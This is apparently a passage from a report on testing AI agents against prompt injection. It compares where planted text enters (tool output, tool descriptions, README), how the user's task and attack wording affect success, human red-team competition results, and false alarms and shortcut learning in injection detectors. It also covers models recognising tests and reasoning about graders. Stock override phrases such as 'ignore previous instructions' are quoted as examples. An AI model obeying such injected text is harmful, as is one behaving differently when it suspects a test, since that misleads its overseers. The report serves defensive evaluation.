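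Format can distort this check as well. Devbunova trained a detector in the usual way, on benchmark questions and ordinary chats, and it labelled 94.5% of chat requests as tests when they had the form of benchmark questions. Training on both formats cut this to 7.2%. However, all her examples of real use came from one collection of chats, so the improved detector may partly have learned to recognise that collection rather than real use in general.

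Neither kind of detector flagged any of 920 prompts from safety benchmarks as a test, which should worry anyone who relies on them. Yet *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, a 2025 study of the larger Llama 3.3 70B, found that its detectors did recognise current safety evaluations. The models and training prompts differed, so either could explain the disagreement. A tester who uses this method should build the direction from several wordings, report the result for each, and include random pushes.

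### What system cards say about injection scores

Many system cards, the reports developers publish on a model's abilities and safety tests, now cover whether the model recognizes that it is being tested. In its card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model mentions evaluation significantly more than earlier models, and that its internal representations can largely distinguish tests from real use. Anthropic has so far seen "only modest behavioral effects". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) tracks what OpenAI calls verbalized metagaming, or reasoning about how a grader will score or reward the model. OpenAI cautions that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish reliability, and that readers should consider this lack together with the findings on awareness.

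Forkast, a news site, reports that the testing organisation Apollo Research found awareness of being tested in 41.1% of Astra's samples at high reasoning effort. Apollo's Hobbhahn had put the rate for Claude Sonnet 3.7 at 1–2%. The difference suggests a rise, but we can tell how large it is only if both figures came from the same tests and counting rules.

It is also hard to interpret an agent's failure to mention a test. OpenAI has a language model read Astra's reasoning for signs of metagaming. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a more capable model would recognise more tests and mention fewer of them. That is possible, but if both remarks and silence count as signs of awareness, no transcript could be evidence that the model was unaware. Changing how much the run looks like a test, or altering the model's internal signal of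 test awareness, can at least produce a result that contradicts the claim that the model took the run for a test.

Direct evidence on this question is scarce for prompt injection. Anthropic's summary for Claude Opus 4.8 mentions a one-week live bug bounty for prompt injection and, separately, "concerning hints" about evaluation awareness. *Claude Fable 5*, a copy of another Anthropic system card, reports that Mythos 5 achieved the best result so far on a prompt-injection benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. It also reports that the model's awareness of being evaluated is significant and not always spoken. Neither summary connects evaluation awareness to the injection tests. Mythos 5 may resist injections equally well in real use, or it may have done well because it recognised the benchmark as a test.

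The claim that awareness of being tested distorts injection scores is therefore an inference from other safety tests. Most of those tests use harmful requests from the user, whereas an injected instruction arrives in material that the agent reads while doing legitimate work. An agent might wonder about the motives of a user who asks for a forged transcript but not about the purpose of a bug fix. In the "vulnfactory" case, an agent did act on what it took to be the purpose of a repository, but the case involved no injection.

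A tester can collect better evidence without access to the model's internals. The tester could run the date-parser attack in an ordinary repository, in one called "parser-benchmark", which suggests a test but no attack, and in one called "injection-tests". After each run, the tester would ask a copy of the agent what it thought the repository was for. The tester should compare ASRs using every run in each repository. Keeping only the runs in which the agent mentioned a test would repeat the problem with QwQ, because an obvious injection can cause the agent both to mention a test and to refuse.

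The answers show whether the names changed the agent's beliefs. If the agent suspects a test equally often in every setting, the tester can't tell from an unchanged ASR whether awareness affects the attack. If suspicion rises from 20% to 80% in "parser-benchmark" and the ASR stays the same, believing that it is in a test of ability probably has little effect on the agent's response to this attack. If the ASR changes only in "injection-tests", the agent may be reacting to the suggestion of danger in the name or to the idea of a safety test, and the tester would need to try more names to tell which.

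## Changing the entry point, the user's task and the attacker

Suppose the date-parser agent ignores the planted instruction as often in "billing-service" as in "injection-tests". Then the folder name doesn't explain the low ASR. But in every run the agent read the same instruction, in the same README, while fixing the same bug. It might follow the instruction if it appeared in a tool description, if the user asked for a different task, or if the attacker worded it differently.

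The entry point, the user's task and the attacker are separate variables, and a tester who changes two at once can't tell which one affected the result. Testers can simply remove a folder name they made up, but they have to vary these three across the choices that could occur in practice, because real attackers choose where to plant text and how to word it, and real users ask for many things.

### The same text in two places

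The entry point is the place where injected text enters the agent's context. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* measured its effect by giving agents in AgentDojo a tool that the attacker controls and planting an instruction in either the tool's output or its description. The text was identical byte for byte in both places, and the user's task, the attacker's goal and the scoring stayed the same. The experiment covered 13 models on AgentDojo's four sets of tasks, which involve banking, Slack, travel and office work.

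| Model | ASR, tool output | ASR, tool description |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 8.8% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 29.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 45.4% | 44.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.9% | 6.8% |

A tester who planted the text only in tool output would have reported that GPT-5.4 resisted every attack. Averaged over all the models, though, the ASR was higher for tool output (37.5%) than for descriptions (31.5%), so neither place is the harder test for every model.

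Moving the text also changed which models looked safer. Of the 78 possible pairs of models, 35 (44.9%) swapped order. Some of these swaps mean little because the two models were close to begin with. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, for example, were less than two points apart on tool output. In the published results for each model, 16 of the 35 swaps involve Gemini-3-Flash or GPT-5.4. Among the other 11 models, 19 of 55 pairs (35%) swapped.

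For most models, testing only tool output would have hidden little risk. Using the worse of the two places for each set of tasks raised the ASR by a mean of 9.1 percentage points, but the median rise was only 1.4. Without Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.4, the mean rise was 2.1 points.

Those two models had the lowest scores of the 13 on tool output, so they looked safest, but they had the largest weakness that those scores didn't reveal. A second entry point is therefore most worth testing when the first one gives a reassuring result.

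The reason the models differ is less clear. A tool's description enters the context before the agent does anything, but its output enters only if the agent calls the tool. The study doesn't report how often each model made that call, so GPT-5.4's zero could partly reflect runs in which the output never entered its context.

The planted text may also have suited tool descriptions better than tool output. It warned that the tool would return corrupted results unless the agent first completed an extra step, which makes sense in a description, but in tool output the warning arrives after the tool has run. The researchers removed parts of the text on some models that were vulnerable to descriptions. The ASR was between 46.7% and 58.3% whichever persuasive element they removed, compared with 42.2% for the full text and 21.7% for the bare instruction. They did not repeat this for tool output or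 try an unrelated attack, so a different text might work better in tool output than in descriptions.

A model's weaker entry point is only partly predictable. When the researchers used three sets of tasks to predict the weaker entry point in the fourth, they were right 76.9% of the time. Knowing who made the model didn't help. In a small follow-up outside AgentDojo, with four models and 160 runs, Gemini-3-Flash was again weaker against injections in descriptions and GPT-4.1 against those in tool output. But Llama 3.3 70B's weaker entry point switched from tool output to descriptions. Its ASR was about 32% for tool output and 5% for descriptions in AgentDojo, compared with 25% and 75% in the follow-up.

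Whether a defence appears to work can also depend on the entry point. On banking tasks with three models, repeating the user's request to the agent cut the ASR for injections in tool output from 18.1% to 10.4%. For injections in descriptions, the ASR was 51.1% without this defence and 54.6% with it. A filter that withholds tools from the agent cut both ASRs to zero, but the share of clean tasks the agents completed fell from 64.6% to 27.1%.

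### Early or late in the task

The position of the injection matters even within tool output. Rashidi (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, planted an instruction in one of the first five tool results of a task and tested GPT-4o-mini on 20 tasks at each position.

| Position of the injection | Obeyed | Reached it but didn't obey | Never reached it | ASR, all runs | ASR, runs that reached it |
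|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 6 | 2 | 60% | 67% |
| Second | 4 | 3 | 13 | 20% | 57% |
| Third | 2 | 5 | 13 | 10% | 29% |
| Fourth | 0 | 4 | 16 | 0% | 0% |
| Fifth | 0 | 1 | 19 | 0% | 0% |

The ASR over all runs falls by two thirds between the first position and the second, mainly because the agent finished before it reached the second tool result in 13 of the 20 runs, rather than because it resisted more injections. Among the runs that reached the injection, the ASR fell only from 67% to 57%. It looks lower at the third position, but only seven runs got that far. The last two positions provide almost no evidence, because every task needed just three tools.

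Even the number of runs in which the agent saw the injection is approximate. Rashidi assumed that if the agent made at least two tool calls, it had seen an injection in the second tool result. But agents don't always call tools in the expected order, and in one scenario the agent called the poisoned third tool first. Searching the messages sent to the model for the planted text would have given an exact count.

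Rashidi concludes that cleaning only the first tool result would have stopped 67% of the successful attacks. That is correct for these runs, but only because the tasks were short. An agent that reads 50 files has many more chances to encounter an injection after the first result, and an attacker who knows that the defence checks only the first result will plant the injection in a later one.

Rashidi tested the same positions on Claude Haiku 4.5, and the ASR was 0% at all of them. This was partly because the model resisted the injections, but it also used tools sparingly and sometimes answered the user without calling any, so the injection never reached it in those runs.

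### What the user asked for

An agent's task determines what it reads and runs, and which instructions seem relevant. In AgentDojo, the average ASR for attacks through tool output was 58.2% on the Slack tasks and 10.2% on the office tasks. The two sets of tasks also differ in their tools and the attacker's goals, so we can't attribute the gap to the user's request alone.

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Payload*, varied the request more directly. Their benchmark, CIPR, uses 20 real code repositories in which an attacker has planted code that sends a system file to an outside server. They asked the agent to install the project, run its tests, fix a reported bug or add a requested feature. They also varied the phrasing of the request and the agent's standing instructions, for a total of 1,920 runs. The results below are for Codex with GPT-5.4.

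| The user's request | Poisoned file | ASR | Agent warned of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the tests | Test file | 45.5% | 9.4% |
| Install the project | Configuration file | 24.9% | 34.9% |
| Add a feature | Test file | 14.8% | 1.5% |
| Fix a bug | Test file | 8.6% | 1.3% |

The paper's abstract puts this difference at up to 4.5-fold, but the highest and lowest rates in its results differ by a factor of 5.3. Either way, a tester who only asked agents to fix bugs would have got a far more reassuring result than one who asked them to run the tests.

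The agent warned of the attack in only 1.3% of the bug-fixing runs, the lowest rate of the four, so the low ASR for fixing bugs is not a sign that it was careful. The attack is code that acts when something executes it, so it can succeed without the agent obeying an instruction. An agent that fixes a bug without running the poisoned test file avoids the attack by luck. CIPR also provides limited evidence about prompt injection as this report defines it, because running a file is a different failure from following an instruction in it.

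The comparison between installing the project and running its tests is also flawed because the poisoned file changes along with the request. Zhu and colleagues argue that an agent treats a configuration file as something to inspect and a test file as something to run. To support this, they looked only at runs without added standing instructions in which the agent had read the poisoned file. The ASR in these runs was 51.3% for running tests and 26.4% for installing, so whether the agent read the file doesn't explain the gap. Their explanation is plausible, but separating the effect of the request from that of the file would require a test with the same poisoned file under both requests.

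The software around the model also affected the ASR. With no added instructions, GPT-5.4 had an ASR of 44.7% when running tests in Codex and 13.1% in OpenCode, another coding agent. A result from one coding agent may therefore not hold for the same model in another.

The phrasing of the request had a smaller effect. Very short, underspecified requests lowered the ASR from 25.8% to 20.5%, and requests full of typing errors left it about the same, at 26.5%. The effect of short requests is probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose the three styles out of 15 that differed most from the ordinary phrasing in a pilot. The paper gives two conflicting explanations for this effect. According to one passage, a vague request makes the agent explore more and discover the poisoned file. According to another, the agent does less work and stops before it reaches the file. The paper supports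 the second explanation with an example in which the agent made 37 tool calls after the short request and 52 after the ordinary one.

Standing instructions about security made the agent warn more often but didn't clearly reduce the ASR. When the researchers added security rules to a set of ordinary instructions, the rate of warnings rose from 10.1% to 14.8%. The ASR fell from 25.5% to 22.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. Many of the warnings came after the planted code had run, so a test that counts warnings as resistance needs to check which came first.

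In the date-parser test, the tester could keep the planted line and its location fixed and change only the request:

- "Fix the date parser" gives the agent little reason to follow anything in the README.
- "Set up the project as the README describes" tells the agent to follow the file that contains the attack.
- "Summarise the README" guarantees that the agent reads the line but gives it no reason to run commands.

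The second request is probably the hardest, because the planted line would sit among instructions the user wants the agent to carry out. If the ASR is low for the first request and high for the second, the agent may have been ignoring the README rather than judging what was in it.

### How the attacker words the instruction

The wording of an attack can matter as much as its position. Rashidi tested GPT-4o-mini with the same 20 malicious goals written in several styles, always placed in the first tool result. Plain instructions with no explanation succeeded in 25% of runs, official-sounding orders in 60%, and instructions that assigned the agent a new role in 75%.

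Rashidi reports that none of the differences was statistically significant, but the planned tests compared each style only with the official-sounding order. Comparing the most and least successful styles (15 and 5 successes out of 20) with the same test gives a p-value of about 0.004, so chance alone would rarely produce such a gap. Picking out the largest difference after seeing the results exaggerates it, and 20 runs per style is few, but the data suggest that wording matters for this model. A benchmark that used only the plain instruction would have made the model look much safer.

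CAISI's red-teamers had already shown this when the attack they developed for one Claude 3.5 Sonnet model succeeded far more often than the best standard attack. An adaptive attacker, like those red-teamers, revises the attack after seeing how the agent or its defence responds. A benchmark with a fixed list of attacks doesn't test this, so its ASR measures how often those attacks succeed, not how often an adaptive attacker would.

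### What hundreds of human attackers found

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 human attackers made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, of which 8,648 succeeded. The 41 scenarios covered coding, ordinary tool use and control of a computer through its screen. In most of them, the attacker had to get the agent to take a harmful action and give the user a final reply that hid it.

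The ASR ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These figures are not directly comparable with the higher ones from AgentDojo, because their denominator includes every draft that a participant tried, and an attack that worked but showed in the agent's reply usually counted as a failure. Participants could also read the conversation so far and knew exactly which action to aim for, advantages that real attackers often lack.

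Counting scenarios gives another picture of the same results. Participants found at least one successful attack on Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds, or 35%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro they found one in all 37. If every attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, an attacker who made 200 attempts would succeed at least once with probability

1 − (1 − 0.005)²⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

Real attempts aren't independent, because people learn from their failures and some scenarios are much harder than others. But the calculation shows why a tester should report how many attempts the attacker had. In the competition, successful attacks against every model kept accumulating at a roughly steady rate, with no sign that the participants were running out of attacks.

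The ASR also varied by type of agent. Across all models, it was 4.8% for tool use, 3.1% for computer use and 2.5% for coding. Most models were weakest in tool use, but Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were weakest in computer use. Gemini 2.5 Pro's ASR was 16.2% for computer use and 8.9% for tool use. A ranking of models on one type of agent may therefore not hold for another.

### Whether attacks carry over between models

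Testers often reuse attacks developed against a different model. To see how well this works, Dziemian and colleagues selected 2,679 successful attacks from the competition and reran them on all 13 models and two others. The attacks succeeded 53% of the time on Qwen3 VL 235B and 2.5% of the time on Claude Opus 4.5.

The results depended heavily on which model an attack had originally succeeded against. The 44 attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44–81% of the time on every other model. None of the attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Claude Opus 4.5, and only 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5. A tester who tries attacks collected on a weak open model against a strong one will probably measure an ASR near zero, even if the strong model is vulnerable to attacks made for it.

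The models' ranking also changed with the set of attacks. Gemini 2.5 Pro had by far the highest ASR in the competition, but on the selected attacks its ASR was 45%, lower than that of Qwen3 VL 235B or Nova 1 Premier. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest ASR in both cases.

These transfer rates may be too high, because participants could take an attack that had worked on one model and adapt it for the next. Many attacks also failed when the researchers reran them on the same model they had worked on before, so a single success or failure is weak evidence of how well an attack works.

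### Thousands of attacks, few techniques

Many successful attacks can come from very few ideas. In the competition, one participant wrote a group of 63 nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

Automated tools can produce even more repetitive attacks. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* describes an experiment by researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology. They ran two published attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against a small model, Qwen3-4B. They then trained a separate copy of the model on each tool's successful attacks and tested both copies against three attacks that neither had seen.

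| Attack tool | Practice tasks broken | Successful attacks collected | Worst ASR after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PISmith | 68.75% | 7,132 | 47.5% |
| RL-Hammer | 33.39% | 4,282 | 27.5% |

The larger collection produced the weaker defence. The researchers attribute this to the tools reusing any trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, across many tasks. Both tools have checks meant to force variety, but the checks compare wording, so RL-Hammer could pass its check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

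The final test used only 40 tasks, so the gap between 19 and 11 successful attacks could be due to chance. That is less likely because the same pattern appeared in three of the four setups the team tried. The researchers don't claim that a lack of variety is the only cause, and they haven't checked their automatic grouping of techniques against human judgement.

Their system, PIPETTE, sorts successful attacks by technique and rewards the attack tool for finding new techniques. It also trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. After this training, according to Help Net Security, standard attacks on AgentDojo succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average on two small models. Attackers that could revise their text about 250 times succeeded on up to 10% of 40 tasks. The researchers had chosen those tasks because they were easy to break on the unprotected model,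 so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Still, an ASR near zero against fixed attacks didn't mean that the agent would resist adaptive ones. Dziemian and colleagues likewise note that adaptive attacks have got past defences with a reported ASR of 0%.

A tester can apply the same idea without special software. Before running the tests, the tester should sort the attacks by how they try to persuade the agent, such as with a claim of authority or a false report that the task is complete. Ten rewordings of one technique then count as one technique with ten examples. Reporting the ASR for each technique also shows when a small group of attacks works, even if a large group of weak ones lowers the overall rate.

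### Choosing a few combinations

Testing every combination soon requires a large number of runs. Three entry points, three user requests and three attack techniques make 27 combinations, and two folder names double that to 54. At 100 runs per combination, the date-parser test would need 5,400 attacked runs.

The tester can first shorten the test by dropping cases that can't happen in the real system. If the company writes all its own tool descriptions and outsiders can't change them, the tester can leave out that entry point and say so. Issue comments have to stay in the test if anyone can post them.

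The tester can then arrange the rest to pair each entry point once with every request and once with every technique. Statisticians call this a Latin square. Here A, B and C stand for three attack techniques.

| Entry point | Fix the bug | Run the tests | Set up the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| README | A | B | C |
| Issue comment | B | C | A |
| Tool description | C | A | B |

This design takes nine combinations instead of 27. Each row contains every request and every technique, so no row has an advantage from an easier request or a stronger technique, and comparing the rows shows the average effect of the entry point. Comparing the columns shows the average effect of the user's request in the same way.

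The design has a serious limit, which is that it can't separate these averages from effects that occur only in particular combinations. Such effects exist. On AgentDojo, Qwen3-32B was more vulnerable to tool descriptions in banking and office tasks but to tool output in Slack and travel tasks. The nine results are therefore a way to find weak spots, and the tester should follow them up:

1. Take the combination with the highest ASR and rerun it to check the figure.
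2. Change one variable at a time from there. Two other entry points, two other requests and two other techniques make six new combinations.
3. Run the worst combination and one ordinary combination again with the other folder name, to see whether the effect of the name depends on the attack.

This comes to 17 combinations instead of 54. Clean runs add little to the total number of runs because they contain no attack, so they need only one set for each request and folder name. If the attack uses an extra tool, the clean runs should include that tool with a harmless description.

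When even nine combinations are too many to test, a few trial runs can show which entry point to use for the remaining tests. The researchers who compared tool output with descriptions simulated this on their own data. They tried five attacks in both places, picked the place where more of them succeeded and used it for the remaining tasks. This gave an average ASR of 44.1%, compared with 37.5% for always using tool output and 46.5% for always using the more vulnerable place. Five pairs of runs thus achieved about 73% of the gain over always using tool output that a full test of both places would have given, and a single pair achieved 42%. These are averages over 13 models, so five pairs could still point to the wrong place for any one of them.

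The tester should record how often the injected text reached the agent in every combination, since an agent that runs the tests may never open the issue comment. The tester should also keep some of the budget for an adaptive attacker at the weakest combination. Letting a person revise the attack 50 times there will probably reveal more about the agent than testing ten more combinations with fixed text.

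## Testing defences that may have learned the label

Many agent systems include a detector, a small classifier that screens each tool output and blocks any that looks like an injection. Others use a model fine-tuned to ignore instructions in data. Both kinds of defence learn from labelled examples and can pick up any feature that happens to separate the attacks from the harmless text. This is called shortcut learning. A defence that relies on a shortcut scores well on tests that contain it but may fail on attacks that don't.

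### A perfect score for the wrong reason

Suppose developers train a detector on attacks that all contain "ignore previous instructions" and on ordinary READMEs that never do, then test it on 100 more of each from the same sources. The detector would get a perfect score whether it recognised planted instructions or only searched for the phrase. Testing it on attacks without the phrase and harmless READMEs that contain it would distinguish the two.

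| 100 texts of each kind | Flagged by the phrase-matcher | Flagged by a true attack detector |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks with the phrase | 100 | 100 |
| Harmless text without it | 0 | 0 |
| Attacks without it | 0 | 100 |
| Harmless text with it, such as a security guide | 100 | 0 |

This is the same crossed design as the folder test, with a phrase instead of the folder name. Real detectors fall between these extremes, and a phrase is the easiest kind of shortcut to spot.

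### Position, trigger words and topic

In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for shortcuts using only harmless prompts, so every refusal was a mistake. They tested two training methods, StruQ and SecAlign, on Llama 3 and Mistral models, along with five separate detectors.

Attacks in the training data often come late in the prompt, so a model could learn to ignore whatever comes last. To check, the researchers put two unrelated exam questions in one prompt and counted how often the model failed to answer each. These are the results for MMLU, a benchmark of general knowledge.

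| Model and defence | First question unanswered | Second question unanswered |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama 3, SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% |
| Mistral, StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% |
| Mistral, SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% |

The Mistral results are better evidence than the Llama results because the Mistral prompts put both questions in the user's message. The Llama prompts put the second question in a separate input field, and StruQ trains models to give such data fields less authority than instructions, so leaving that question unanswered may be the intended behaviour. "Unanswered" also includes replies from which the scorer could not extract an answer, so some of these cases may be badly formatted answers rather than refusals.

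The undefended models left at most 4% of questions unanswered, but, according to the paper, they received the questions one at a time. A follow-up with five questions per prompt gives a fairer comparison. The undefended Mistral model kept answering throughout, while the StruQ version answered far less often from the second question on.

To test the effect of trigger words, Li and colleagues describe adding a word common in attacks, such as "sudo" or "override", to a harmless prompt. As a control, they add a random technical term of similar length and the same part of speech to another copy of the prompt. If the model refused both copies more often than the original, the cause would be the insertion and not the word. They say the random terms did not increase refusals but give no figures.

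The paper's largest reported effect of trigger words is also hard to interpret. Lakera Guard, a commercial detector, flagged 9.1% of ordinary harmless prompts and 58.5% of a different set of 113 prompts that contained three trigger words each. The paper attributes this effect to a single word. Comparing the same 113 prompts with and without their trigger words is a cleaner test.

| Detector | Flagged with trigger words | Flagged without them |
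|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| Lakera Guard | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| FMOPS | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 87.6% | 86.7% |

The words account for most of Prompt Guard 2's false alarms and over half of ProtectAI v2's, but only about a fifth of Lakera Guard's. Deepset flags nearly everything with or without the words.

The evidence for an effect of topic is weak. Defended models scored lower on exam questions, which are unlike their defence training material, but the study has no set of familiar topics for comparison. Three of the four averages for these models also match those from the two-question prompts, so the position effect may explain most of the drop.

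### Harmless text that resembles an attack

People who work on software security often write about attacks, and a detector that blocks their text disrupts their work. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, assembled 1,472 harmless prompts on subjects such as system prompts and security. They took 872 from public collections of instructions and conversations and wrote the other 600 themselves.

The researchers' best detector had an F1 score of 0.988 out of 1 on ordinary test data. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of flags that are correct. The detector flagged only 1.2% of ordinary harmless text, but it flagged 31.4% of the public prompts about security and 48.1% of the ones the researchers wrote.

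A simpler detector, which weighs single words and word pairs, suggests how this happens. It treated words such as "disregard", "hidden" and "instructions" as strong signs of an attack. It assigned an attack probability of 0.717 to a request to explain why the phrase "disregard your system prompt" is risky. Shire and Kim could not inspect the best detector in the same way, so they only suspect that it relies on similar associations.

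Raising the threshold, the score above which a detector flags a text, did not solve the problem. Keeping F1 at 0.95 or higher still meant flagging at least about 23% of the public prompts, on average over five training runs. In one of those runs, the detector gave 32% of all the harmless security prompts an attack probability of at least 0.9, so these were not borderline cases.

Training on harmless prompts of this kind nearly eliminated false alarms on the researchers' own test prompts but barely reduced them on public ones. After Shire and Kim added 419 handwritten examples, the false-alarm rate fell from 48.1% to 0.1% on their own prompts and from 31.4% to 31.0% on the public prompts. The detector had apparently learned what the researchers' harmless examples looked like. Testing only on their own prompts would have made the problem look solved. Training on prompts from the public collections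 might work better, but the study did not try it.

The public prompts are also a deliberately hard sample, chosen by subject, so 31% is not an estimate of the false-alarm rate in ordinary use.

### Holding out a whole dataset

Developers usually test a detector on examples set aside at random from the datasets they trained it on. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured how much this inflates the results. It combined 18 datasets containing about 105,000 prompts in total, covering injections, openly harmful requests and attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules. Six of the datasets contain only attacks and five contain only harmless text, so a detector can often classify a prompt correctly just by recognising which dataset it came from. Emails from the Enron archive, for example, are always harmless.

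Fomin's detectors use a language model's activations to score each prompt. Fomin measured their performance by AUC (also called AUROC), the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. Fomin calculated it once with ordinary random splits and once by testing on each dataset in turn after training on all the others.

| Model supplying the activations | AUC, random splits | AUC, whole dataset held out |
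|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Some of the drop may come from the calculation, which pools scores from separately trained detectors whose scales can differ. But accuracy also fell on individual datasets. With Llama, it fell from 94.5% to 69.1% on one dataset and only from 97.9% to 96.7% on another, although each pair of figures comes from different samples. The detector built on Llama caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a set of injections aimed at agents, without having trained on it. The one built on the smallest Qwen model caught none, a failure that an average over datasets would hide.

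To test whether the detectors could be using the source as a shortcut, Fomin first trained a classifier to name the dataset each prompt came from. It was right 96.6% of the time, which shows that the information is available but not that a detector uses it.

The next step was to break the activations into features that ideally each stand for one concept, and to look at the weight *w* that the detector gives each feature. A feature's retention is

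*r* = the smallest value of (*w* with one dataset left out ÷ *w* with all datasets).

If a feature's weight is 2.0 with all the datasets and 0.06 when one is left out, its retention is 0.03, and nearly all its value came from that dataset. Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if its retention was 0.5 or less. On Llama, 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features were shortcuts by this measure. Six of these were active at least 1.5 times as often on attacks as on harmless text, so a simple check comparing those rates would have passed them. The share of features counted as shortcuts depends on the cutoff, though, and rises from 14% at 0.3 to 56% at 0.7.

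Removing the 14 features changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features compensated for them. Fomin does not claim that the 14 features cause the gap. A new dataset may also contain a kind of attack that was absent from the detector's training data. A drop on held-out datasets therefore shows that the ordinary score doesn't carry over to new data, but it doesn't identify the cause.

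### Searching the training data

A tester who uses somebody else's detector can't retrain it with a dataset left out, but can check whether its training data includes the test data. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) evaluated 15 released detectors, and only two came with enough information for this check.

One defence, PIGuard, had the best score on BIPIA, a benchmark of instructions planted in emails, tables and answers about code. Liu searched PIGuard's training data for the first 80 characters of each BIPIA attack, ignoring differences in spacing and capital letters. The search found 65 of the 75 text attacks in BIPIA's training half and none from its test half. It also found 31% of the benchmark's harmless emails.

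At a false-alarm rate of 1%, removing the attacks that PIGuard had trained on lowered its detection rate only from 97.9% to 95.1%. The drop was small because the two halves of BIPIA contain similar attacks in the same kinds of document. Deleting exact duplicates is therefore not enough to make a test independent. It would also leave in any paraphrases of the training attacks.

A detector can miss an attack in a new setting even if it trained on the attack's wording. PIGuard's training data contained 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attacks, but as short prompts. When Liu put all 62 into tool output, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs containing attacks it had trained on and 55.8% of those containing the other nine. This suggests that the form of the surrounding text matters more than the attack's wording, though nine attacks is a small sample. Horizon-Labs, the other detector, had trained on instructions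 planted in documents and tool output. It did best on both agent benchmarks, although Liu found no overlap between its training data and the benchmarks.

### Ordinary tool output and a fixed false-alarm rate

Liu's test material closely resembled what a detector screens in an agent. Liu ran the correct tool calls for each task in AgentDojo and in τ-bench, which simulates customer service, without a language model, so the outputs were certain to be harmless. Liu then planted injections, repeated the calls and labelled every output that had changed as injected. An earlier attempt to search for the injected text had failed because AgentDojo changes the line breaks in long text when it formats its output.

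At its default threshold, PIGuard flagged 29.5% of AgentDojo's harmless outputs, including a message that said only that a password had been updated. If every flag stopped the task, these false alarms would have stopped 59.8% of tasks. A detector's false-alarm rate on prose doesn't predict its rate on AgentDojo's outputs. ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 30.1% of AgentDojo's outputs.

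A detector can catch more attacks by flagging more text, so detection rates are comparable only at the same false-alarm rate. Liu set each threshold so that the detector flagged 1% of the harmless text in each benchmark. The last column of the table uses the default thresholds instead.

| Detector | BIPIA attacks caught | AgentDojo attacks caught | τ-bench attacks caught | AgentDojo tasks stopped by false alarms |
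|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 59.8% |
| Sheltron | 57.2% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 28.9% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 17.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 2.1% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 0.0% |

At its default threshold, PIGuard caught 73.1% of the AgentDojo attacks but also flagged 20% of the harmless outputs in that test. The detection rate alone would make it look like a useful defence.

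Liu compared the rankings with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. When detectors were ranked by attacks caught, the correlation was 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo and 0.28 between AgentDojo and τ-bench. Neither differed significantly from zero, but with so few detectors the test could miss moderate agreement. When detectors were ranked by false alarms, the correlation between the two agent benchmarks was 0.67, so a detector that over-flags one agent's tool output will probably over-flag another's.

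### A procedure for testing a defence

These results suggest the following steps, which a team can apply to a detector for the date-parser agent.

1. Hold out whole sources. If the team trains the detector, it should leave out one dataset at a time and report each result. If it uses a released detector, it should search any published training data for the test's attacks and its harmless text, and also test on material from its own repositories.
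2. Fill all four groups in the phrase example. Harmless text with attack words should come from real issue reports and security guides, not only from the team. Attacks without those words should sit inside real documents.
3. Set the threshold on harmless tool output from the agent's ordinary work, then check the false-alarm rate on a second sample.
4. Report the share of attacks caught at that threshold, separately for each source and group.
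5. Count the ordinary tasks that false alarms would stop.

The second step uses real documents because the surrounding text can hide an attack. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) gave ProtectAI v2 a set of mildly worded instructions, first alone and then inside documents. The average attack probability it assigned fell from 0.523 to 0.070. The average was 0.600 with 600 characters of meaningless padding but 0.007 with a coherent document of the same length, so length does not explain the drop.

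Biswas also shows why the third step needs a second sample. Biswas set the thresholds of three detectors so that each flagged 1% of the harmless prompts in one dataset, then applied the same thresholds to another dataset's harmless prompts that contained trigger words. ProtectAI v2 flagged 46% of them, and two versions of Prompt Guard 2 flagged 19% and 13%.

Even a false-alarm rate of 1% can be expensive for an agent that reads a lot. If false alarms were independent and each one stopped the task, an agent that read 50 harmless outputs would lose the task with probability

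1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%.

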